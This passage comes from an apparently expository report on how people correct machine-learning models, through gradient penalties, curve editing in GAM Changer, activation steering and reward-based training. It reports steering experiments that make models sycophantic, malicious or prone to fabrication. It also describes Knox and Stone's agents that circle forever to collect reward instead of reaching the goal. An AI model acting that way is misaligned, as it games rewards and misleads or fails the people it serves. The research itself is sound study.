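The spam filter has two classes, so the gradient for the link is w₂ × (1 − 2p), where p is the spam probability. With the even split, an email with both features has p = 0.82 and a gradient of −0.95, whose square is 0.91. The loss for the answer itself is only 0.20. Training can remove the 0.91 by moving the weight from the link to "prize", without changing the answer.

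The penalty would also be zero if the filter gave every email a spam probability of 50%, so a strong penalty can ruin the filter by pushing it toward that result. Ross and colleagues found that when λ₁ is too large, the model does no better than guessing. They recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the loss for wrong answers are about equal, which for this email means a λ₁ of about 0.2. Choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy doesn't work, because the validation data usually contain the same misleading feature.

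The main advantage of gradients over LIME here is speed, because every marked example has to be explained again on each training pass. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one image of a handwritten digit, while computing a gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 images would take about 26 hours with LIME and 3 seconds with gradients.

On digit images with misleading grey patches, the penalty raised a network's test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level it reached on images without patches. As with CAIPI's clothing images, the researchers had added the patches themselves and knew where they were. On the small coloured images, they could use the penalty to switch a network from the corner rule to the top-row rule by marking about 1,000 examples, 5% of the total. Marking 50 was enough if every training step included some marked examples.

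### A shortcut in plant images

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus, using images that record many wavelengths of light. One network reached 99% accuracy, suspiciously high for such a hard task. Maps of the image regions that influenced its predictions showed that it was using the gel under the leaf samples.

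A plant expert marked the gel as irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty. They applied the penalty to a late layer instead of to single pixels. Values in that layer correspond to regions of the image. They then tested the network on the original kind of images and on images whose background they had replaced with a uniform value.

| Test images | Accuracy without the correction | Accuracy with it |
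|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its own average | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves, so guessing scores 50%. The corrected network was slightly less accurate on the original images, but the other tests show that it had learned much more about the leaves. The method was less successful with ordinary colour photographs, where it lowered accuracy from 89% to 87% and didn't fully stop the network from using the background.

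The plant expert knew that the gel was irrelevant but could not always identify the relevant features. Schramowski and colleagues note that at an early stage of the disease, not even an expert can be certain what a valid explanation would look like. Marking irrelevant features is easier than marking the right ones, which may be why all of these methods have the expert mark what is irrelevant.

Sometimes the expert can't even do that. Ross and colleagues suggest training one model, marking the features with its largest gradients as irrelevant, training another model that has to avoid them, and repeating this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. The expert then compares several models that are about equally accurate for different reasons. On the digits with grey patches, a single repetition restored normal accuracy even though nobody had marked the patches. By the last repetition,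 some models had started using the patches again, so the expert has to inspect each model rather than assume the latest is best.

### Advice to a paper recommender

*LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) lets people recommend features as well as reject them. On a website that recommends computer science papers, users see four terms under each paper, such as "agents", and can ask for more or less of each. The recommender represents each paper as a list of numbers from a neural network rather than by these terms, so a simpler model chooses the terms that best account for the recommender's scores. When a user asks for more about "agents", the program finds the 100 papers in which that term is most prominent, averages their numbers, adds the average as one paper that the user liked, and retrains the recommender.

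Twenty-one people with experience of reading such papers each built a feed on a topic of their choice twice, once using the terms and once rating only whole papers. About half started with each version. All 21 said the version with terms gave them more control, and 17 trusted it more. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it 3.85 on average, compared with 3.38 for the other version.

Participants then rated new recommendations from both feeds without knowing which feed each came from. The feeds built without the terms scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The study is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the terms, but it shows that people's sense of control can increase without any measurable improvement in the result.

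Simulations with the records of 30 other feeds were more favourable. Adding the users' advice on terms raised the quality of the ranking from 0.884 to 0.899 (1 is perfect) when the recommender had two rated papers, and from 0.908 to 0.913 when it had ten. The improvement was statistically significant only when all the training sizes were combined. Advice on features seems to help most when the model has few training examples, as it did with EluciDebug.

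Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with 20 image classifiers. When the classifiers started with two labelled images, correcting their explanations raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 8.2 points for adding two more labelled images. When they started with ten, correcting explanations had no significant advantage. Each correction also brought in similar unlabelled images, which the classifiers given only extra labelled images never received, so even the early advantage of 1.1 points may not come from the corrections themselves.

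Four participants complained that a single click on a term changed the paper recommender's feed too much, and the researchers later reduced the effect of each click. Others kept seeing terms they had already rated. The terms that best explain a recommendation are often ones the user has already approved, so a system that shows only the most accurate explanation soon leaves the user with nothing to correct.

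These experiments date from 2015 to 2020, and most of the models were simple classifiers or small networks. The experiments show how each kind of correction works, but they are weak evidence of how much it would improve a current language model. CAIPI's copies should be the easiest to transfer because they need only a model that someone can retrain. The gradient penalty needs access to the network's internal calculations, and an input gradient for one word is hard for a user to interpret. A language model can also give its reasons in plain words, but these may not match the calculation that produced the answer, so it helps to remove the supposed reason from the input and check that the answer changes before trying to correct it.

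### Correcting named concepts

Concepts are often better units for a correction than pixels or single words. A doctor would rather tell a model "that isn't a fracture" than mark 400 pixels. A *concept bottleneck model* makes this possible because one part estimates how strongly each of several human-named concepts is present, and another part computes the answer from those estimates alone.

Suppose a spam filter of this kind uses two concepts:

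score = −2 + 3 × (promises money) + 2 × (hides its sender)

A bank writes to a customer about interest on a savings account. The filter estimates 0.9 for "promises money" and 0.1 for "hides its sender", so the score is 0.9 and the spam probability is 71%. The customer sees the estimates and sets "promises money" to 0. The score falls to −1.8 and the probability to 14%.

This *intervention* corrects one prediction but leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so next month's letter from the bank will again get 71%. To change the model, the customer can save the corrected estimate as a label and retrain the part that recognises the concept. They could also lower the weight of 3, but that would affect every email that really does promise money.

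An intervention helps to locate the fault. If correcting the concept values corrects the answer, the model has trouble recognising a concept. If the answer is still wrong when all the values are right, either the weights are wrong or the model lacks a concept it needs, such as whether the customer has an account with the bank.

The survey by Teso and colleagues lists several methods that change the model itself. In some, the user corrects which concepts a prediction relies on, and the system retrains the model with an extra loss term similar to the gradient penalty. Other methods in the survey let the user edit a rule that the system applies to the model's output. Such a rule can change every prediction it matches without changing the model.

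### Whether the order of cases biases people

Someone who sees a model make ten mistakes in a row may start to reject its good explanations too, while someone who sees ten good explanations may start to approve everything. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, report that earlier studies disagreed about whether order has this effect. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw correct answers first relied on a system too much and people who saw errors first trusted it too little, but the participants could not correct the system. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) let people make corrections and found no effect of order, though they measured only what people said about their trust.

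In December 2025, Pesenti and colleagues published two larger experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each containing a face and a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could decide when it appeared to make mistakes.

In the experiment on order *within a session*, 359 people each judged 40 images, and 60% of the boxes each person saw were right. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. In all three groups, the participants' own boxes covered about 76% of the face on average, and the groups rated the classifier nearly identically.

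The only clear effect was on how people corrected wrong boxes on difficult images. Among people who had seen most of the errors early, their boxes overlapped the classifier's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Perfect corrections would have overlapped by about 12%, since half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face. Seeing mistakes early made people slightly less likely to follow the classifier later, which helped here because its boxes were wrong.

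The experiment on order *between sessions* had 354 participants in three groups. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the classifier's boxes were right, depending on the group. Participants were then told that the model was being updated, and all three groups did the same second session, with 60% of the classifier's boxes right. In that session, participants' own boxes covered 78% of the face in every group, and the first session had no significant effect on how closely they followed the classifier. When the classifier's box was wrong, the group averages ranged only from 68% to 70%. People may have reset their expectations after the supposed update, which would be a reason to tell users whenever a model has changed.

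Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for this kind of correction. That seems right for tasks where people know what the right answer looks like, as with faces. The experiments don't cover a plant expert who is unsure which spots matter and might rely more on the model's early explanations. They also lasted only minutes, and no real model learned from the corrections.

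The difficulty of the images mattered far more than their order. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 88% of the face on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. A team collecting such corrections can easily shuffle the cases, but it would probably gain more by giving people longer than six seconds for the hard ones, or by asking two people and comparing their answers.

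## Adjusting thresholds, model components and activations

A user can also change a trained model directly, without labelling data or retraining it. These adjustments alter how the model turns an input into an output, unlike the live learning-rate changes described earlier, which alter how a model learns. The table lists the adjustments by how deep in the model they act, starting with those closest to the output.

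| Adjustment | What changes | When it takes effect | Which outputs can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | The cut-off applied to the finished score | Immediately | Cases that score between the old and new cut-offs |
| Feature weight or curve | How much one feature adds to the score | As soon as the program recalculates the scores | Every case with an affected value of that feature |
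| Internal activation | Numbers inside the network while it runs | From the next output | Anything the model produces while the change is switched on |

Deeper adjustments can reach more kinds of behaviour, but their side effects are harder to foresee.

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a hospital model estimates how likely each of 1,000 patients is to have an infection, and 100 of them have it. The hospital can set the probability threshold for flagging a patient at 0.5 or 0.3.

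| Threshold | Infections found | Infections missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 91.5% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 85.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 avoids 25 misses and adds 90 false alarms. If each miss does harm M and each false alarm does harm F, the total harm is 40M + 45F at 0.5 and 15M + 135F at 0.3. The lower threshold does less harm only if 25M is more than 90F, which means a miss must be more than 3.6 times as harmful as a false alarm.

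The model's test results can't show whether a threshold of 0.3 is better than 0.5, because that depends on how much harm an untreated infection causes compared with an unnecessary treatment, which is a value judgement. Choosing 0.5 for its higher accuracy is a value judgement too, because accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, report that physicians preferred false alarms to misses when predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In prostate cancer screening, they note, false alarms are the greater risk. The same test results could therefore justify 0.3 for sepsis and 0.5 for prostate cancer.

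The break-even ratio also depends on how common the infection is. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had it and the model worked equally well, the lower threshold would find 5 more infections and raise 98 more false alarms. A miss would then have to be 19.6 times as bad as a false alarm for the lower threshold to break even. A clinic where the infection is rarer shouldn't simply copy the hospital's threshold.

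The hospital should work out the ratio by counting errors, because the model's probabilities may be wrong. Only 25 of the 115 patients between the two thresholds (22%) have the infection, although the model gave each of them a probability of at least 30%. If the probabilities were accurate, a patient at 30% would be worth flagging when a miss is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. The counts give a ratio of 90/25, or 3.6, but this is uncertain with so few patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 5.6.

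Moving the threshold never changes the order of the scores. If a healthy patient scores 0.9 and an infected one scores 0.2, any threshold that flags the infected patient also flags the healthy one. To correct that, the user has to change how the model calculates the score.

### Editing one curve at a time

In the spam filter, every extra link added the same 0.5 to the score. A *generalized additive model* is more flexible because it gives each feature its own curve:

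score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is a fixed starting number, and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first curve at this patient's value of the first feature. For a yes-or-no prediction, the formula from the spam filter turns the total into a probability. People can plot every curve, see how much each feature contributes, and change one curve without touching the others. (Some versions also have terms for pairs of features, which an edit to a single curve leaves in place.)

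Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves with a mouse. The user can select part of a curve and drag it, replace it with a straight line, flatten it to the height of one end, force it to rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect.

A physician on the team used it on a model trained on the records of 26,564 children to predict which would be treated for sepsis. The temperature curve had a peak near 96°F (35.6°C), which made that temperature look more dangerous than 95°F. The physician knew of no physiological reason for this and drew a straight line across the peak. The physician also levelled a dip between 103 and 104°F, which was probably there because doctors wait to see whether medicine brings a fever down before they treat for sepsis. The model had learned from treatment records, so the dip may have reflected what doctors do rather than how ill the children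 were.

Some irregularities are worth keeping. In the curve for breathing rate, a straight line would have removed the bumps above the normal range, but also a plateau between 8 and 28 breaths a minute above normal. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe at these rates but seldom need treatment for sepsis. So the physician instead used the tool that forces a curve to rise, which removes the dips with the smallest change needed.

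### Pneumonia and asthma

Another model, trained on 14,199 patients, predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma than to those without. Wang and colleagues suspect that patients with asthma received earlier and more intensive care, so more of them survived. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, the hospital might deny patients with asthma this care.

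After discussing this with a physician, the team deleted the effect of asthma, so asthma no longer changes the predicted risk. Suppose asthma had taken 0.3 off a patient's score, leaving it at −2.0. Without that reduction the score is −1.7, and the predicted risk rises from 12% to 15%. The edit is cautious, since asthma may well make pneumonia more dangerous. Researchers can't tell by how much from the records, because they describe patients who had already received extra care.

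More records from the same hospitals would contain the same pattern. The unedited model would even score better on a held-out test using those records, because the test patients with asthma also received the extra care. The case for the edit therefore rests on medical knowledge. A model retrained without the asthma feature could learn the same pattern from a related one, such as wheezing, whereas deleting the effect after training leaves the other curves unchanged.

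The team also edited the age curve, which dropped so steeply after 100 that centenarians appeared to have the same risk as people 30 years younger. The data contained few people of that age, and those few might have been unusually robust. The team raised the predicted risk for centenarians to the level of slightly younger patients.

GAM Changer recalculates the model's errors after each edit, for all cases, for the selected part of the curve, or for a group such as women. Accuracy over all cases can hide an edit's effect on a small group. The age edit lowered accuracy over all 5,000 patients loaded into the program by only 0.0004, but it affected just 28 of them, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two more of those 28. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. GAM Changer logs each edit with the user's reasons,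 can undo any of them, and requires the user to confirm them all before saving.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards can't stop someone from adding a harmful bias or fitting the curves to quirks in the data. In both medical examples, the 5,000 patients came from the training data, so the errors were not counted on held-out data. The article gives no evidence on whether the edits improved patients' care.

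Seven data scientists tried the program on a model that predicted whether people would repay loans. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the online forum of a software library for such models, so they were probably well disposed to it. Their disagreements are more informative. The model gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying, and five of the seven found this plausible because such people may have little experience with loans. Even with that explanation, they differed on whether to change the score. Two of the five raised it, one kept the pattern, and one wanted to ask finance experts first.

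### Adding a direction to a network's activations

Neural networks don't have a separate curve for each feature. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an *activation*. *Activation steering* changes this list while the model runs:

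h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction associated with some trait, and α sets how strongly to push the activation in that direction. The model's parameters stay the same, so setting α to zero restores the original behaviour.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants its support assistant to sound warmer. The simplest way to find v is the *difference in means*:

1. Collect pairs of replies to the same customer questions, one warm and one cold.
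2. Run all the replies through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for the warm replies, average those for the cold ones, and subtract the second average from the first.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation has only two numbers, one that rises with warmth and one that rises with length. The warm replies average (5, 4) and the cold ones (3, 3), so v is (2, 1). Adding v once to a cold reply's activation moves it from (3, 3) to (5, 4). The reply becomes warmer but also longer, because the warm examples were longer. With α = 3, the activation becomes (9, 6), far outside the range of the examples.

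Another way to find v is to train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations and use its weights as the direction. A program can also train v directly to make the model most likely to produce the desired replies. A third method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits activations into many components, each with its own direction. People can often name these components by looking at what activates them.

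### Why large values of α damage the output

A large α exaggerates everything mixed into v, such as reply length in the shop's case. It also drowns out information already in the activation, including the reply's topic. In one common version of the method, v has a length of 1 and the program multiplies α by the length of h. If v is at right angles to h, an α of 0.5 turns the activation by 27 degrees, an α of 1.5 by 56 degrees and an α of 3 by 72 degrees. At an α of 3, most of the activation is the added direction, and later layers may never have received anything like it during training.

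The safe range of α depends on the method and the model. *DimSteer*, a writing program described below, limits α to between −1.5 and 1.5, after its developers tried values up to 3 and read the results. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), where the task was to judge arguments by their logic, the best settings were about 0.4 to 0.6. The text remained largely fluent at those values and clearly deteriorated at 0.8 and above.

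Pushing every token equally hard may add to the damage. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without a prompt that asked for a certain trait. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Their own method imitates this by calculating a separate strength for each token:

h' = h + α × λ(h) × v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

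Training fits w, b and v so that the steered activations, or the resulting text, resemble those that a successful prompt produces. When λ(h) is zero, the method does not steer at that token.

They tested this on three small language models, steering them to be sycophantic, malicious or prone to making things up. With steering at a single layer, varying the strength raised the average trait score from 57 to 67, from 50 to 75 and from 49 to 61, while keeping the text as coherent as it was with prompting. With steering at every layer, scores were much higher and varying the strength made little consistent difference. Later layers may redistribute a uniform push to the tokens where it belongs.

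### Testing a suspicion about one image

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, studied how people use steering to investigate a wrong prediction. They gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a web tool for CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions. A sparse autoencoder splits each image's activation into components. The tool ranks them by *attribution*, the size of a component multiplied by the rate at which the prediction changes with it. This estimates how much the component contributed. The user can check the estimate by moving a slider m, which rescales the component's size a:

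a' = a × (1 + m)

At m = −1 the component disappears, and at m = 1 it doubles. This is the same as adding αv to the activation with α = m × a, so the same slider position affects each image differently. If the component is absent from an image, a is zero and the slider does nothing.

In one task, text written on an image overrode what the image showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved the predicted job toward a lower-status one. All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, taking an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. Seven did so by turning down components they suspected. One participant, on the text task, cut the probability of "zebra" from 72% to 11% and then raised "banana" to 80%. Another corrected the prediction in the same task in four attempts without recognising the problem.

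Only one of the eight understood how the slider scaled a component. Four thought they were adjusting the network's weights, and a fifth thought they were fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Either would change how the network handles later images, but the slider changed only the current run, so someone who misunderstood it this way might believe they had repaired the model.

Each task had two images, and the study didn't test whether the slider settings that repaired one prediction helped or harmed predictions for other images. Three participants pointed out that correcting individual predictions doesn't show that a fix generalizes. One suggested displaying a score for the whole model beside each local repair so that people could weigh the two. The tasks were also easy because the cause of the error was visible in the image. Steering helped these experts test an explanation,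 but Labarta and colleagues did not show that it can fix a model.

### Sliders for writers

With most steering methods, someone must first decide which trait to steer. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) instead finds traits in how the model's outputs vary. It generates 30 versions of a text from the same prompt and averages the activations of each version. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the versions differ most. A second language model compares the texts at the two ends of each direction and names the difference. For a message about an urgent software failure, the program offered sliders for urgency, formality and directness.

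Sixteen people revised the same five texts with sliders and with written prompts, using the same small language model. Half started with each method.

| | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand, median (1 to 7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort, median | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration, median | 5 | 2 |
| Success as participants saw it, median | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per text | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Revisions per text, median | 3.5 | 4.5 |

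Participants made more revisions in less time with sliders than with prompts, although the program took about 15 seconds to respond to a slider. But they split eight to eight on which method they would rather use for their own writing, and nine to seven on which gave them more control. Those who preferred prompts liked being able to describe exactly what they wanted. Several participants wanted to use both. The program allows this, but participants had been told to rely on the sliders during the slider part of the study.

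These results show convincingly that sliders felt easier, but no independent readers compared the texts, so it's unclear whether they were as good. People may have finished sooner because they settled for whatever the sliders could do.

It is also unclear whether finding the traits in the activations matters. Fifteen of the 16 participants said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. But when Mallavarapu and Gu showed the labels to eight other people, they said they would have thought of 52% of them. These eight found 81% of DimSteer's labels useful, compared with 84% of those suggested by GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chat model. They still preferred DimSteer's sets of three labels in 21 of 32 choices. Sliders with suggested labels might work just as well if they simply rewrote the prompt, but the study didn't test this.

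When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, participants gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, close to neutral. Thirteen of the 16 checked the results in a view that highlighted every change to the text.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench*, which Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, is the usual starting point for comparing these methods. A model has to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in one of 500 concepts, which may be unrelated to the instruction. Another language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how clearly the concept appears, how relevant the answer is and how fluent it is. The score is their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

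Heyman and Vandeputte reprint the earlier AxBench scores beside their own, for two small Google models from 2024. *LoRA* is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added parameters.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a sparse-autoencoder component | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Steering with the difference in means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 |
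| Full fine-tuning | 0.71 | not reported |
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's steering, at every layer | 0.87 | 1.12 |

Simple steering did far worse than prompting. The newer method did better than prompting because the concept appeared more clearly. On the smaller model, however, it made the answers noticeably less relevant.

It was less successful with formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 72% of them with the best version of the method, compared with 86% with prompting. Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write. One fixed direction might produce more sections, but it can't set the number to exactly three.

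*SteerScope*, the newest benchmark found for this report, adds a much wider check for damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, as changes from the unsteered model on the same scale from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

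| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 concepts instead of 50) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's steering, at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
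| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Difference in means did worse than prompting on every measure. The other three methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but made the answers less relevant. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this task, since an answer about tax that has to mention volcanoes will stray from the question. Steering toward warmth or formality might reduce relevance less.

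The ratings are also rough. In AxBench, the automatic judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between human raters.

Steering outperformed prompting on the logic task in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The models had to judge whether an argument was valid, even when its conclusion was implausible. In English, steering scored 95 on one model and 98 on another, close to fine-tuning's 99 on both. Prompting the models to reason step by step scored 82 and 70. Steering may therefore be useful when a model fails to follow instructions, although step-by-step prompting is only one way of prompting.

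### Side effects on other traits

Yang and colleagues measured eleven possible side effects. Besides relevance and fluency, they tested knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, formatting, truthfulness and two forms of social bias. They also measured how often the model complied with harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. Applying Heyman and Vandeputte's method at every layer worsened the models' scores by 11% and 12% of each measure's range, averaged over all eleven. Side effects generally grew as steering became stronger.

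Every activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. This held for over 99% of a million random weightings of the eleven measures, and for about 90% when a few measures received most of the weight. Steering can still be the better choice for someone who needs a concept to appear more strongly than prompting allows and can accept the side effects.

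The average also hides the fact that methods that did well on one measure often did badly on another. On the larger model, the methods' ranking on refusals of harmless requests had little or even a negative relation to their rankings on most other measures. Weak steering sometimes improved a model's score on a knowledge test, and reversing the direction removed the gain or lowered the score. The directions for those concepts evidently also affected the model's knowledge. A shop that steers its assistant toward warmth should therefore check the properties it wanted to protect, such as the warning about damaged batteries, even if they seem unrelated to warmth.

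The shop can combine a prompt with steering. In Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting tests on four models, adding single-layer steering to a prompt raised the share of instructions followed from 73% to 90%, 67% to 83%, 62% to 86% and 86% to 93%. The coherence of the text fell by 0.2 to 6 points out of 100. The shop could write the best prompt it can, add steering with a small α, and raise α only while the replies get warmer and still include the battery warning.

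## Steering with rewards and ratings

The shop's staff must decide what to change before they can steer a support assistant with a prompt or an added direction. With rewards, they only judge what the assistant has just done, and a program works out the change. Almost anyone can do this, but the program must assume what people mean by their rewards, and that assumption is often wrong.

### From a keypress to an update

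TAMER is a framework for using a person's rewards to train an *agent*, a program that acts step by step. Knox and Stone (2014) used it for experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, where online workers trained a simulated robot to find water in a walled grid of 30 cells. Workers pressed one key to give a reward of +1 and another to give −1. The robot moved about every 0.8 seconds, and the shortest route took 19 moves.

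A keypress changes the robot's behaviour in three steps:

1. The program divides the reward among recent moves, because people react late. It assumes a delay of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. If the trainer presses the +1 key 0.25 seconds after a new move begins, 60% of that window falls within the previous move. That move gets 0.6 of the reward and the new one gets 0.4.
2. A model learns to predict the reward the person would give for each move in each cell. If it predicted 0 for the previous move, the update takes the prediction about a fifth of the way to 0.6, or to 0.12 (a loop gain of 0.2).
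3. The agent chooses the move with the highest predicted reward.

Because the model predicts rewards, the trainer doesn't have to judge every move again each time the robot returns to a cell. The third step doesn't account for rewards that might come later.

### From a choice to a score

Someone who gives a reply about a kettle 0.7 today may give it 0.5 tomorrow. Choosing the better of two replies is often easier, and a *reward model* can turn such choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person prefers A is

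P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the spam filter's formula applied to the difference between scores. Training also uses the filter's loss, with the person's choice as the correct answer.

Suppose the reward model scores reply A at 1.2 and reply B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that people will choose A 69% of the time. If a member of staff chooses A, the loss is 0.37. If they choose B, it is 1.17, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. If we treat the two scores as the parameters, a step of half the slope moves each by 0.5 × 0.69, or 0.345. The scores become 0.855 and 0.745, and the predicted share choosing A falls to 53%. If the person had chosen A, the same step would have moved each score by only 0.155, because the model already gave A the higher probability.

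In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) use this loss to train the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their reward model scores each reply using the character's description and the conversation so far. They filter the pairs by differences in length and number of emoji, because the model might otherwise learn to reward long replies instead of good ones.

The chat model then learns from the reward model by *reinforcement learning*. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to read these replies, so a few thousand human choices can shape millions of them, but any mistake in the reward model affects them too.

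Adding 10 to every score would leave all the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But the overall level of reward can matter a great deal for an agent that collects rewards over many steps, and people tend to set it high.

### Generous and early rewards

In a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal, people trained a simulated agent to bake a cake. Knox and Stone report that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards during the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Over the whole session, 69.8% of rewards were positive. Knox and Stone found the same bias in two of their own earlier experiments, where 45 of the 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of those 45 had trained Tetris agents that played too badly to clear ten lines a game.

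The cake trainers also used rewards to guide the agent's next action, although Thomaz and Breazeal had said they couldn't tell it which action to take. Trainers could attach a reward to an object, and Amershi and colleagues describe how people rewarded objects they wanted the agent to use, such as an empty bowl within its reach. If the program credits every reward to past actions and the agent has just put down the flour, a reward meant for the bowl teaches it to put down flour. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and the algorithm to accept guidance about future actions, the agent learned significantly better.

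People may find rewards too limited on their own. In a 2011 study by Kaochar and colleagues, people could teach a simulated drone by demonstration, by giving examples of a concept, or by feedback. Nobody used feedback alone, and most people gave it after teaching in another way. A researcher secretly produced the drone's responses, so the study shows how people prefer to teach but not which method works best.

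### An agent that avoids its goal

Generous rewards cause problems when an agent plans ahead. The agent adds up the rewards it expects, multiplying each by a *discount factor* γ for every step until that reward arrives. Only the next reward counts if γ = 0, while a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as an immediate one if γ = 1.

Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for each reasonable-looking step and +1 for reaching the goal, which ends the task. An agent that walks in a circle forever collects 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + …, which adds up to 0.5 / (1 − γ). The table compares this total with the agent's other options when it is next to the goal.

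| Discount factor | Circle forever | Take the goal now | Take one more step, then the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1 | 1.49 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth 5. Finishing now is worth 1, finishing after one more step is worth 1.4, and finishing after two is worth 1.76. Each further delay raises the total toward 5 without reaching it, so the agent never finishes. An agent that counts only the immediate reward takes the goal. The trainer could fix the problem by giving more than 5 for the goal, but would need to know the discount factor to choose that number. At 0.99, the reward would have to be more than 50.

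Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. They first looked for it in a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, using reward models from 19 people who had trained the car earlier. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. In every case the agent collected more predicted reward with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, even though it failed the task.

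The original trainers had worked with an agent that counted only immediate rewards, and they might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. So in the grid experiment, 42 people trained robots that already used one of five discount factors. The robots still did worse as the factor rose, and the difference between factors of 0 and 0.9 was significant (p = 0.03). In 35 of the 42 reward models, at least one loop earned a positive total, so a robot with a discount factor of 1 would have kept circling. People tried to adapt. Most of those training robots with factors of 0.99 and 1 punished more than they rewarded, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked.

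### Making the goal worth reaching

One remedy is to set the discount factor to zero, as TAMER does, so that the agent considers only the immediate reward for each move. The trainer then has to reward every good move, including those that are useful only for what they lead to, and the agent learns which moves to make without learning their goal.

Knox and Stone's other remedy lets the agent plan ahead but removes the penalty for finishing. When the robot reaches the water, it returns to the start and can go on collecting rewards. With γ = 0.9, reaching the water is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5, because the robot can still circle afterwards. That is more than the 5 it would get by circling forever.

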